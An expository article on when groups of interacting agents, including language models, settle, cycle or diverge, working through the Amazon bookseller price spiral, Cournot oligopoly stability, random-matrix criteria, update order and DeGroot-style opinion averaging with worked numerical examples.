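# Stability and convergence of AI agents whose outputs depend on one another

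## Coupled agents and the ways they can settle

Agents are coupled when at least one agent's output is an input to another, so that influence can return to its source. Two pricing programs that read each other's prices are coupled, as are language models that answer one another's messages and trading systems that act on a market price their own orders move. Testing one agent alone shows how it responds to a given input but not which inputs the other agents will produce in reply, and the group's behaviour depends on both. The group may settle, repeat a cycle, diverge or become unpredictable, even when every agent works as its owner intended. Most of the mathematics predates AI and comes from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how quantities change when the same rule acts on them repeatedly.

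### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at UC Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers had new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, dates the post to 22 April. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

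The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath posts $99.83 and bordeebook then posts $126.84. In the next round they post $126.63 and $160.89. After 52 rounds, less than two months at a round a day, bordeebook's price is above $23 million. The actual price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. By 19 April somebody had noticed, and profnath's copy cost $106.23. Bordeebook soon followed to $134.97, the same multiple as before.

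Neither program was faulty alone. If a human seller holds at $100, profnath's program posts $99.83 and stops, and bordeebook's posts $127.06 and stops. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else, while bordeebook had none and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in. Both are ordinary ways to run a shop. The runaway came from the product of the two programs' factors, which appears in neither program.

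The *state* of such a system is the list of quantities that determine what the group does next, which here are the two prices. The *update rule* turns the present state into the next one. A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, and the booksellers had only one, a price of zero. A fixed point is *stable* if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Zero was not stable because, ignoring rounding to the cent, any price above it starts the climb. The *loop gain* is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks after one trip round the feedback loop. It was about 1.27 for the booksellers, since raising bordeebook's price by a dollar makes it $1.27 higher one round later than it would have been.

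Suppose bordeebook had instead charged $20 plus half of profnath's price. From $100, its price would fall to $69.92, $54.90 and $47.40, approaching $39.93. The loop gain is now 0.499, so the distance to $39.93 roughly halves every round. This approach to a fixed point is *convergence*. The price of $39.93 is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that nearby states approach. Its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that lead to it, contains every possible price. Convergence doesn't imply that $39.93 is a fair price for the book or that it covers bordeebook's costs.

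A single number fed back through one loop settles if the gain is between 0 and 1. With many agents, a matrix replaces the single gain, and the order in which the agents move also matters.

### What the long run can look like

A deterministic group, one whose agents use no chance, can do five broad kinds of thing in the long run.

- It can approach one fixed point from every start, as in the altered bookshop.
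- It can have several fixed points. Let three agents answer yes or no, and let each adopt the majority answer. All-yes and all-no are both fixed points, and the basin of all-yes is every start with at least two yeses. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) treats large populations of language models this way, with a mean-field model: one that tracks the share of agents in each condition and ignores individual chance events. Unanimity on a label is a fixed point there only if an agent whose memory holds nothing else is certain to produce that label again. To test its stability, one adds a small share of dissenters and computes whether that share shrinks or grows. (A fixed point need not be agreement. Two camps that each keep their own answer are at rest too.)
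- It can repeat a cycle. Two agents each choose heads or tails, both at once. One copies the other's last choice, and the other takes the opposite of the first agent's last choice. From heads–heads the pair goes to heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads and back to heads–heads, for ever.
- It can be chaotic. Let one agent announce a number x between 0 and 1, let a second reply with 1 − x, and let the first then announce four times the product of the two. Start at 0.300, and ten rounds later the number is 0.04. Start at 0.301, and it is 0.62. This growth of tiny initial differences into large ones is *sensitive dependence*, and together with bounded, non-repeating motion it marks chaos. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, knew of no sighting of chaos in frontier AI systems at that time, though theorists had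 found it in many models of learning agents.
- It can grow without bound, like the booksellers. In practice something outside the rule ends this, such as a person, an empty account or a limit in the software. A cap of $1,000 in bordeebook's program would have turned the runaway into a stable fixed point, with the two copies resting at $1,000 and $998.30.

### Agents that choose by chance

A language model usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so a group of such models may never settle on fixed outputs the way two pricing programs can. The probability of each output can still settle.

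Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, offer a compact model of this. They ran two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 200 rounds and sorted the outputs into three classes: failed generation (F), a category D that their classifier code picks out, and everything else (O). In the model, an agent moves between F and O and between O and D, but never directly between F and D, and each move has a fixed probability. In an illustration with round numbers, an agent in F moves to O with probability 0.3 per round, one in O moves to F or to D with probability 0.1 each, and one in D moves back to O with probability 0.2. In the long run, the agent spends about 18% of its rounds in F, 55% in O and 27% in D. At those shares, the agent is as likely in any round to go from F to O as from O to F (about 0.055 each way), and the same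 holds between O and D, so the shares stay constant even though the outputs keep switching between classes.

The experiment also bears on whether tests of single agents carry over to groups. At the lower of two randomness settings, each copy alone produced D in about 4% of rounds. When messages ran one way, the receiving copy produced it in about 25% of rounds, and when they ran both ways, the rate rose for both copies. A recorded stream of messages from a third copy had much the same effect, so new input was enough to cause the increase without a feedback loop.

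*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) similarly describes a whole group of language models as a Markov chain (a process in which the next step depends only on the present state) over distributions of meaning. In this idealisation, the variety of the output decays exponentially towards a limit. The paper treats the idealisation as a heuristic guide and does not claim to have established it for real systems. The term "chaos" also needs care here because, as Hammond and colleagues point out in a footnote, it has a rigorous definition only for deterministic systems.

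### Fixed agents and agents that change

Bordeebook's factor stayed at 1.270589 while its price rose into the tens of millions. The two programs affected each other's outputs but did not change each other's rules. If bordeebook's program had lowered its factor after every week without a sale, the factor would have become part of the state.

Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction between non-adaptive and adaptive agents. With non-adaptive agents, the actions and the environment change but the strategies stay fixed. Adaptive agents also change their strategies, through a learning algorithm with its own settings, such as the learning rate. Coupling through learning is harder to study because an agent in the group may have changed since it was tested.

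Language models are hard to place on either side of this distinction, because their parameters can stay frozen through a whole conversation while the growing text changes what they produce. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls the process mutual in-context learning, since each model picks up evidence from the others' sampled outputs. One can treat the text as part of the state and the model as a fixed agent, or treat the text as something the model has learned. Unlike with retraining, deleting the text undoes the change.

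### Settling, predictability and correctness

Whether a group settles, whether anyone can forecast what it will do, and whether the outcome is correct or desirable are separate questions. People easily confuse them because the answers agree in well-behaved cases.

If two of the three agents that adopt the majority answer start with the same wrong one, all three hold it after one round, and the rule keeps them there. Language models show a weaker version of this. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), small teams of models debated logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth, or may do either. Agents that started a debate round in a correct majority were still correct at the end more than 97% of the time. Of those that started in a wrong majority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in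 3.6%. For the lighter model, a wrong majority was nearly as stable as a correct one, so the stability of an agreement was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Debate still helped overall, and on the smallest puzzles the teams' accuracy rose from 17% to 69%.

The agreement may also be shallower than it looks. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave the same wrong answer to each of four language models. Models that gave in still carried the linking fact behind their original answer in their internal activations, though Llama showed this clearly only when the experimenters hid or removed its earlier answer. An observer who records only the stated answers therefore sees a settled group but misses part of its state.

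It is easy to find coupled agents that never settle but are still predictable. The heads-and-tails pair repeats its cycle every four rounds, so after 1,000 rounds it will be in the same state as it is now. The booksellers' prices did not settle either, but Eisen could forecast them to five significant digits.

In the reverse case, the group always settles, but on an outcome set by chance. Copying alone can produce this. Suppose ten agents each hold a label, three of them A and seven B, and at every step one randomly chosen agent copies another. An A-holder is exactly as likely to convert a B-holder as the other way round (21 chances in 90 for each), so the expected share of A stays at 30%. The group is certain to become unanimous eventually, with A's share at either 0 or 100%, so A must have a 30% chance of winning. Mathematicians call this the voter model, and Tanaka uses it as the limiting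 case for language models. The proof covers only pure copying. For agents that move only part of the way towards what they receive, Tanaka observed a winner in each simulation run but did not prove that there must be one.

Real models behave much like this. In Tanaka's experiments, 24 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed on one of three labels, although the task had no built-in preference, and the winning label differed from run to run. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, found the same pattern with copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Tanaka concludes that agreement among language models is not, on its own, evidence of collective reasoning.

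Group outcomes can also become more predictable without becoming more correct. When Tanaka's agents chose between the names "Dog" and "Cat" for the same object, groups of 8 settled on either name, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat" because a faint bias outweighed the sampling noise. Minegishi and colleagues mixed larger and smaller Claude models in equal numbers and started each kind with its own meaningless label. The larger model's label prevailed in 81% of trials, although neither label was more correct than the other.

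### Why a list of equilibria is not enough

Game theory has traditionally studied groups like these through the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Hammond and colleagues call this concept static and propose treating the group as a non-linear dynamical system instead, in which settling into an equilibrium is only one possible behavior.

The heads-and-tails pair has an equilibrium that it never reaches. In game terms, the copying agent wins when the choices match and the other wins when they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with heads half the time. Instead, each agent makes the best reply to the other's last move, and the pair cycles through its four states. Each agent does choose heads exactly half the time, so someone who looked only at the averages would think the pair was at equilibrium. A group already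 at an equilibrium would stay there, but whether it gets there, from which starts and how fast depends on the update rule, which is not part of the definition of an equilibrium.

More refined rules do not remove the problem. Economists and game theorists have proposed dozens, often specifically to reach a Nash equilibrium, but *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that they fail to converge to one in general games. The known guarantees mostly concern special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games. Heads-and-tails belongs to this class, but the guarantees hold only for suitable rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) makes the stronger claim that in some games even approximate equilibria cannot account for all of the long-run behaviour.

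So Hammond and colleagues look for kinds of motion, including feedback loops, cycles and chaos. Their main example of a feedback loop is the 2010 flash crash in US shares, and they also cite the Amazon booksellers. The cycles they list include some among learners that would each converge if alone. They add phase transitions, in which a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, creates or destroys attractors and the group's behaviour shifts abruptly. In one of their examples, a change in how much trial-and-error learners explore can alter both the number of equilibria in a game and which of them are stable.

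## Feedback strength, the number of agents and the order of updates

Whether a group returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance depends on how strongly the agents respond to one another, how many there are, and when each one updates. The basic calculation needs only the slope of each agent's response near the fixed point.

### The test at a fixed point

Suppose two agents update at the same time, each replying to the other's last output. At the fixed point, the second agent's output is raised by a tiny amount v. Any smooth response is close to a straight line over so small a range, so the first agent's next output changes by about a × v, where a is the slope of its response. One round later, the second agent's output changes by about ab × v, where b is the slope of its own response. The disturbance dies out if ab is between −1 and 1 and grows if ab is outside that range.

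Whether a pair is stable depends only on the product of the two agents' slopes. With slopes of 5 and 0.1, a disturbance of 1 in the second agent's output becomes 5 in the first agent's and then 0.5 back in the second's. The pair is stable, but someone who watched only the first step would see a fivefold increase. The booksellers' product was 1.27, so a disturbance grew each time it came back. If the product is negative, the disturbance comes back with the opposite sign, and the pair circles the fixed point once every four rounds. The heads-and-tails pair does this without getting any closer to the fixed point.

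With more agents, a disturbance can travel by many routes at once, so the slopes are collected in a matrix, the *Jacobian*. The entry in row i and column j is how far agent i's next output moves per unit change in agent j's present output. Multiplying the list of disturbances by this matrix gives the list one round later. Some patterns of disturbance are only scaled by this multiplication, and the scaling factor is an *eigenvalue* of the matrix. (A complex eigenvalue describes a pattern that also rotates, as in the circling pair.) The *spectral radius* is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every small disturbance eventually dies out. If it is above 1, almost every small disturbance grows. At exactly 1, stability also depends on how the responses curve. For the two agents, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of ab, which gives the same condition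 as before.

### Local and global stability

The Jacobian test covers only small disturbances. Suppose one agent squares the number it receives and the other passes the result back unchanged. Zero is a fixed point, and the slope of the response there is zero, which is the most stable result possible on the test. Starting from 0.9, the numbers shrink towards zero (0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19), but starting from 1.1 they grow without limit (1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59). Zero is therefore *locally* stable but not *globally* stable, which would require every starting value to lead to it.

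Stefan Banach's contraction mapping theorem of 1922 gives a condition for global convergence. If an update always reduces the distance between any two states to at most q times what it was, for some fixed q below 1, then the group has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from every starting state. The space of states must have no gaps, meaning that any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. There can't be two fixed points, because an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. The group converges because each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance.

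A practical way to check for contraction is to add up the absolute values of the slopes in each row of the Jacobian. If every row's sum stays below some q < 1 at every possible state, and not just at the fixed point, the theorem applies. The same sums bound the eigenvalues. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses to explain stability, each eigenvalue lies in a disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. A designer can therefore check one agent at a time. However, the check rejects many groups that would settle. For example, the pair with slopes 5 and 0.1 fails, but it passes if the first agent's output is measured in units seven times as large, which changes the slopes to about 0.71 and 0.7.

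The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, is a version from control engineering that requires even less knowledge of the agents. An agent's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output signal to the size of its input signal, measured over whole histories. If two agents form a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, a bounded disturbance from outside produces only a bounded response. The agents may have memory, internal lags and nonlinear responses, and applying the theorem requires only a bound on each agent's gain, not its equations.

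### Theocharis's firms

The standard example of a group that becomes unstable as it grows is Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose the price is A minus the total output, and each unit costs c to produce. A firm that expects the others to produce a total of O maximizes its profit by producing (A − c − O)/2. It therefore produces half a unit less for each extra unit it expects any other firm to produce, so the slope between any two firms is −1/2.

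In 1960 Theocharis asked what happens if each firm, in every round, gives its best response to what the others produced in the previous round. The outcome depends on two patterns of disturbance. If one firm is slightly above its equilibrium output and another is equally far below, total output is at equilibrium, and each firm halves its own deviation in the next round. If all n firms are above equilibrium by the same amount d, each responds to the others' excess of (n − 1)d by producing (n − 1)d/2 less than its equilibrium output. The eigenvalue for this common error is therefore −(n − 1)/2, which is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four.

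The table follows one firm's output when A − c is 60 and every firm starts one unit above equilibrium.

| Round | Two firms (equilibrium 20) | Three firms (equilibrium 15) | Four firms (equilibrium 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| 1 | 19.50 | 14 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 20.25 | 16 | 14.25 |
| 3 | 19.88 | 14 | 8.63 |
| 4 | 20.06 | 16 | 17.06 |
| 5 | 19.97 | 14 | 4.41 |
| 6 | 20.02 | 16 | 23.39 |
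| 7 | 19.99 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 20.00 | 16 | 30 |
| 9 | 20.00 | 14 | 0 |

Because a firm can't produce a negative amount, the four firms end up alternating between 0 and 30, the amount a monopolist would choose, instead of making the ever larger swings that the linear calculation predicts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that, with a linear price, constant unit costs that may differ between firms, and no negative outputs, simultaneous best responses always end either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of exactly two rounds. The Jacobian test correctly predicts that the four firms will leave their equilibrium, but it doesn't predict where they will go.

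The argument is older than Theocharis. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) recounts that Palander published it in 1939 and had presented much of it at a conference three years earlier. Puu finds the result uncomfortable because economists expect a market with many firms to approach perfect competition. He traces the instability to the assumption of constant unit cost. A firm whose unit cost never rises can grow without limit, and so can each competitor added to the market. When he gives the firms capacity limits that shrink as the number of firms grows, the instability disappears.

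I think the general lesson is the right one to take from Puu's repair.

Stability depends on the combined response, which is the slope times the number of other agents, so a group can grow and stay stable if each agent's response weakens in proportion. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014), in *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, weaken the response by letting the firms' products differ. A number γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, the slope becomes −γ/2, and the equilibrium is stable as long as the number of firms, n, stays below 1 + 2/γ. Four firms need γ below 2/3, and six need it below 2/5. According to *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), adding competitors can also enlarge the range of stable settings when the firms don't all decide in the same way.

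### Moving part of the way

The simplest remedy for overcorrection is for each firm to move only a fraction a of the way from its last output to its best response. Every eigenvalue λ of the old system then becomes 1 − a + aλ. For the common error this is 1 − a(n + 1)/2, which stays above −1 exactly when a is below 4/(n + 1). For the differences between firms it is 1 − a/2, so those differences always shrink. Three firms settle for any a below 1, four for a below 0.8, and a hundred for a below about 0.04.

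Fisher (1961), in *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution*, was among the first to study speeds of adjustment in this model. Szidarovszky, Smith and Rassenti, in *Cournot Models*, give a stability condition for firms with unequal speeds. The sum of a/(4 − a) over all firms must stay below 1, where a is the fraction of the way each firm moves. A firm that moves all the way contributes 1/3 to this sum, and one that moves a quarter of the way contributes 1/15. Two firms that move all the way therefore contribute 2/3, and the group still settles if four quarter movers are added. A fifth quarter mover brings the sum to exactly 1, and the group no longer settles.

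Damped updates converge slowly when there are many firms. If the firms start at different outputs and all use the same a, the best value is a = 4/(n + 2), and each round then reduces the error to n/(n + 2) of its previous size. That fraction is two thirds for four firms and 98% for a hundred, so halving the error takes a hundred firms 35 rounds.

Smaller steps can stop overshooting but not runaway growth. In a single loop with a gain of −2, each round reverses and doubles the error. Moving only half of the way each round changes the factor to −0.5, and the loop settles. With a gain of +2, moving half of the way gives a factor of 1.5, and no positive fraction brings it below 1. Both loops fail the condition of the small-gain theorem, which depends only on the size of the gain. If both booksellers had moved only part of the way to their target prices, the book would still have reached millions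 of dollars, but later. In general, a small enough step works if every eigenvalue of the undamped system has a real part below 1. This is also the condition for stability when agents adjust continuously instead of in rounds, and Szidarovszky and colleagues prove that Cournot's firms meet it for any number of firms and any adjustment speeds.

People seem to damp their responses without instruction. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, had 48 participants play firms in markets of four for 40 rounds. To make Theocharis's process as likely as possible, an on-screen calculator showed the best response to any total the others might produce. In half of the markets everyone could adjust in every round, and theory predicted that total output would swing between 0 and 198, but it did not. Over the last 20 rounds it averaged 84, close to the equilibrium of 79.2.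 Results were similar in the markets where a random device sometimes blocked adjustment.

Participants moved all the way to the best response in only about 5% of cases. Their choices fitted a mixture of best response and imitation of the others' average. Imitating the average leaves the total unchanged, so it has the same effect on the common error as not moving. Huck and colleagues calculated that the four-firm market settles if best response has a weight below 0.8. The result is consistent with the mathematics, because the participants' slopes were not −1/2. But a prediction from the payoffs alone can fail badly, because stability depends on the slopes of the agents' actual behaviour. A program written to play the exact best response would lack the stabilising effect of imitation.

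### Large groups with random coupling

Theocharis's firms all push one another in the same direction. In 1972, the ecologist Robert May instead considered a large system whose parts push one another up or down at random. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), ecologists at the time tended to think that having many interactions between species helped an ecosystem absorb shocks, and May built a counterexample. In his model, each species alone would return to its resting level after a disturbance. He then added interactions between a share C of the possible pairs of species, with random strengths of mean zero and standard deviation σ.

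Allesina and Tang (2012), extending May's work, explain that the eigenvalues of such a system with n species fill a disc of radius σ√(nC). The system is stable if this radius is smaller than the strength with which each species regulates itself, so when that strength is 1, the criterion is σ√(nC) < 1. The same inequality holds for agents that update in rounds and ignore their own last output, because the disc is then centred on zero and its radius is the spectral radius.

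The square root appears because random influences partly cancel. With σ = 0.05, the spectral radius is about 0.5 for 100 fully linked agents and reaches 1 at 400 agents. Cutting three quarters of the links raises this limit to 1,600 agents, while doubling σ instead lowers it to 100.

The result for random slopes depends heavily on their mean being zero. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* shows that a nonzero average can add one eigenvalue far outside the disc. If the average slope is m, that eigenvalue lies near nm, so it grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square root. In the group of a hundred, an average slope of 0.02 puts it near 2, which makes the group unstable even though the random part alone would be comfortably stable. Theocharis's market has no randomness and an average slope of −1/2. Copies of one AI model are probably more like that market than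 like May's ecosystem, because they will tend to react to the same input in the same direction.

Stability also depends on the correlation within pairs. When the effect of i on j tends to have the opposite sign to the effect of j on i, as between predator and prey, the disc of eigenvalues becomes an ellipse that is narrow along the real axis and tall along the imaginary one. The narrower width helps stabilize a system that adjusts continuously, but the greater height increases the spectral radius, which makes agents that update in simultaneous rounds less stable.

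May's criterion also assumes that a fixed point exists. An ecosystem needs one at which every species has a positive population, and a market of firms needs one without negative outputs. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) argues that the existence of such an equilibrium must be established before its stability is tested. In the paper's random model, with interactions as strong as May's scaling allows, large systems never have one. The criterion is better used to understand how risk grows with size and connection than to test whether a particular group is stable.

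### The order of updates

So far all agents have updated at once. Suppose three agents each output −k times the sum of the other two, with k positive. If they update simultaneously, the eigenvalues of the update matrix are −2k, k and k, so the outputs converge to the fixed point at zero only for k below 1/2. If they take turns, each using the latest outputs, they converge for every k below 1.

Suppose each of three agents sets its output to −k times the sum of the other two outputs, with k = 0.6 and all outputs starting at 1. If the agents update simultaneously, each one's output is −1.2 after the first round, then 1.44, −1.73 and 2.07. If they take turns, the first agent moves to −1.2, the second sees this and moves to 0.12, and the third moves to 0.65. After four rounds of taking turns, the outputs are about −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06.

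Taking turns works here because every agent's move minimizes the same total, as far as that agent can alone. The total is half the sum of the squared outputs plus k times the sum of the products of each pair. For k below 1, its only minimum is where every output is zero, so the moves lead there. If two agents move at the same time, the total can rise even though either move alone would have lowered it. At k = 1, many combinations of outputs share the minimum, and the group stops at the first one it reaches.

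Cournot's firms have k = 1/2 and also have such a function, which makes their market what game theorists call a potential game. Liu and colleagues note that any number of these firms reach equilibrium if they update one at a time. Huck and colleagues had shown earlier that the firms also reach equilibrium if each has some fixed chance, however small, of keeping its last output, because chance eventually produces a series of moves that leads there.

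When the agents reinforce one another, so that no slope is negative, the linear system settles under turn-taking if and only if it settles under simultaneous updating, by a 1948 theorem of Stein and Rosenberg. With mixed signs, turn-taking can make a system diverge even though it would settle under simultaneous updating. Suppose three agents follow the rules x₁ = 2x₃ − 2x₂, x₂ = −x₁ − x₃ and x₃ = −2x₁ − 2x₂, and all start at 1. Simultaneous updating brings all three outputs to exactly zero in three rounds. If the agents instead take turns in that order, their outputs after three rounds are 24, −28 and 8, and they keep growing.

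AI agents that communicate over a network often update asynchronously. Each answers when it has finished computing, and it may work from messages that others have since replaced. In 1969, Chazan and Miranker found the condition under which a linear system settles despite such updates. It depends on the spectral radius of the matrix formed by replacing every slope with its absolute value. If the spectral radius is below 1, the group settles under every order of updates, provided that no agent stops updating for good and the age of the information has an upper limit. If it is 1 or more, at least one schedule that meets these two requirements prevents settling, though the group may still settle under many others. Finding how much delay a particular loop tolerates requires a separate calculation.

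For two agents the condition is again that ab lies between −1 and 1, so order and delay can't destabilize a stable pair. For the three agents above, it requires k below 1/2. In large random groups it is much stricter than May's criterion, because absolute values can't cancel. The hundred agents with σ = 0.05 have a spectral radius of 0.5, but if their slopes follow a normal distribution, taking absolute values raises it to about 4. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* gives the average radius of a Gershgorin disc as on the order of σ√(nC), but a sum of absolute values grows with nC. Guaranteeing stability under every schedule therefore requires agents to depend on one another more weakly as the group grows, which gives a designer who can control the schedule a reason to do so.

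### What the tests require of a language model

All of these tests assume that one can describe outputs as numbers, measure the distance between two outputs and bound the slopes. The Jacobian test also assumes that the update rule stays the same from round to round. If the rule changes, the agents can pass the test in every round and still diverge. For example, if the pair with slopes 5 and 0.1 swap slopes after each round, the product stays at 0.5, but one of the two disturbances grows 25-fold every two rounds because the agent responding to it always has the slope of 5. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe a related problem inside a single AI controller, where adjusting parameters and switching between strategies can each be stable alone but unstable together. Language models are also exposed to the problem of a changing update rule, because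 the text they respond to grows during a conversation.

The slopes are hard to define. If the model always picks its most probable next word, the same input in principle gives the same output, and a small change to the input usually changes nothing. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, which would pass any stability test based on slopes, but at some points the output jumps to a different answer and the slope is undefined. If the model samples its words, the slope has to be defined using the probabilities of its outputs. Both cases also require choosing a way to measure the distance between texts. For example, two recommendations that differ only in the word "not" are close if distance is measured by counting differing letters, even though they lead the next agent to act very differently.

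One workable approach is to measure how a model's probability of answering yes changes with the share of messages in favour. If it answers yes 40% of the time when 40% of the messages it reads are in favour, and 55% of the time when 60% are, its slope over that range is 0.75. Precise estimates require many samples. With answers near an even split and a ten-point change in the input, 5,000 sampled answers at each end still leave a standard error of 0.1 in the slope, which is too large to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. The result also holds only for that model, wording and range. Contraction and small-gain conditions require an upper bound over all inputs, but the largest slope found in testing is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

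Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, avoid the problem by assuming a bound on the model's error instead of deriving one from its responses. They treat the error as a random disturbance that is large only with limited probability, and they require the response of the conventional controller beneath the model to this error to have a bounded slope. Engineers can analyse that controller, and the language model affects the analysis only through the size of its errors. Du and Chan call the resulting stability statement a design template, not a theorem, because each system needs its own evidence that the error bound holds.

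## Agreement by averaging, and the effect of late correction

The stability tests require the slope of each agent's response to every other agent. For agents that exchange beliefs, the simplest assumption is that each agent's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs it reads. The slopes are then the weights, and one can calculate whether the group will agree, on what, and how quickly.

### DeGroot's model

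The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of agreement by averaging in 1974. Each agent holds a belief expressed as a number, such as the probability it gives to some claim. In every round, all agents update their beliefs at once. Agent i's new belief is the sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ over all agents j, where xⱼ is agent j's current belief and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives it. No weight is negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and an agent can give weight to its own belief.

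In an example with three agents in a line, A and C each give half their weight to themselves and half to B, the middle agent. B gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of the others.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.534 | 0.525 | 0.516 |

The beliefs approach 0.525, although the plain average of the starting beliefs is 0.6. B's low starting belief gets half the weight because both of the other agents read B, while A's and C's get a quarter each. In general, the final belief is the sum of πⱼxⱼ(0) over all agents, where xⱼ(0) is agent j's starting belief and πⱼ is its influence. The influences add up to 1, and each agent's influence is the sum of its readers' influences, each multiplied by the weight the reader gives it. The formula doesn't take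 accuracy into account, so the group ends at 0.525 even if the claim is true and A had good reason to be 90% sure of it.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together guarantee agreement. Every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through other agents, and at least one agent must give some weight to its own belief. Two groups of agents that never read each other's outputs fail the first condition and can settle on different beliefs.

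The second condition fails when two agents adopt each other's belief completely. If they start at 0.8 and 0.2, they swap values every round and never converge. If the first agent instead gives its own belief a weight of 10%, the pair converges to about 0.516, but slowly, because each round reverses the gap between them and shrinks it by only a tenth.

The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the table of weights. The largest is always 1, and it belongs to the pattern in which everyone's belief shifts by the same amount, which averaging leaves unchanged. This is therefore the borderline case of the spectral-radius test. After a disturbance the group returns to agreement, but on a different value. In the three-agent line, raising B's belief by 0.1 at any point raises the final belief by 0.05. Every other pattern is some kind of disagreement, and under the two conditions they all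 shrink to zero. The slowest shrinks each round by the factor |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the three-agent line this factor is 0.5, so the gap between A and C halves every round.

Disagreement takes ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds to halve. If each of twenty agents gives equal weight to all twenty, they agree after one round. If they are instead arranged in a ring, and each gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each neighbour, λ₂ is about 0.976 and disagreement takes 28 rounds to halve.

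### Agents that keep their first opinion

In the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, agents never entirely give up their first belief. Each agent gives a weight s to the average of current beliefs and the remaining 1 − s to its own first belief. With s = 0.8, the three agents above settle at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.52. For A, whose first belief was 0.9, the final average of A's and B's beliefs is 0.55, and 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62.

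The agents settle into a stable disagreement. Current beliefs carry only 80% of the weight, so Banach's theorem applies and there is exactly one fixed point for a given set of first beliefs. If something disturbs the current beliefs, they return to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.52. An observer who sees that the agents' beliefs have stopped changing and still differ can't conclude that the agents ignore one another.

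In both models, every belief stays within the range of the initial beliefs, because a weighted average can't lie outside the numbers being averaged. This makes averaging easy to test on language models.

### How well averaging describes language models

Yazici and colleagues put 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks and had them discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent how heavily to weigh its own previous opinion, and a separate model scored every message from "against" to "for". Disagreement shrank roughly exponentially, and its halving time closely followed the formula with λ₂. But DeGroot's formula predicted the right category of final opinion (for, neutral or against) in only 32% of experiments, where guessing would get 33%. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that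 started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, opinions drifted the other way.

A small constant pull on every agent would produce both results. Suppose each of the three agents in the line gives 10% of its weight to a built-in belief of 0.2 and 90% to the usual average. After three rounds they agree to within 0.03, at about 0.44. They then move together, reaching 0.24 by round 20, and would end at 0.2 whatever their starting opinions. The network still determines how fast they converge, but no longer affects their final value. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a bias term of this kind to DeGroot's model, because the Friedkin–Johnsen model ties agents only to their first opinions and so can't represent such a bias.

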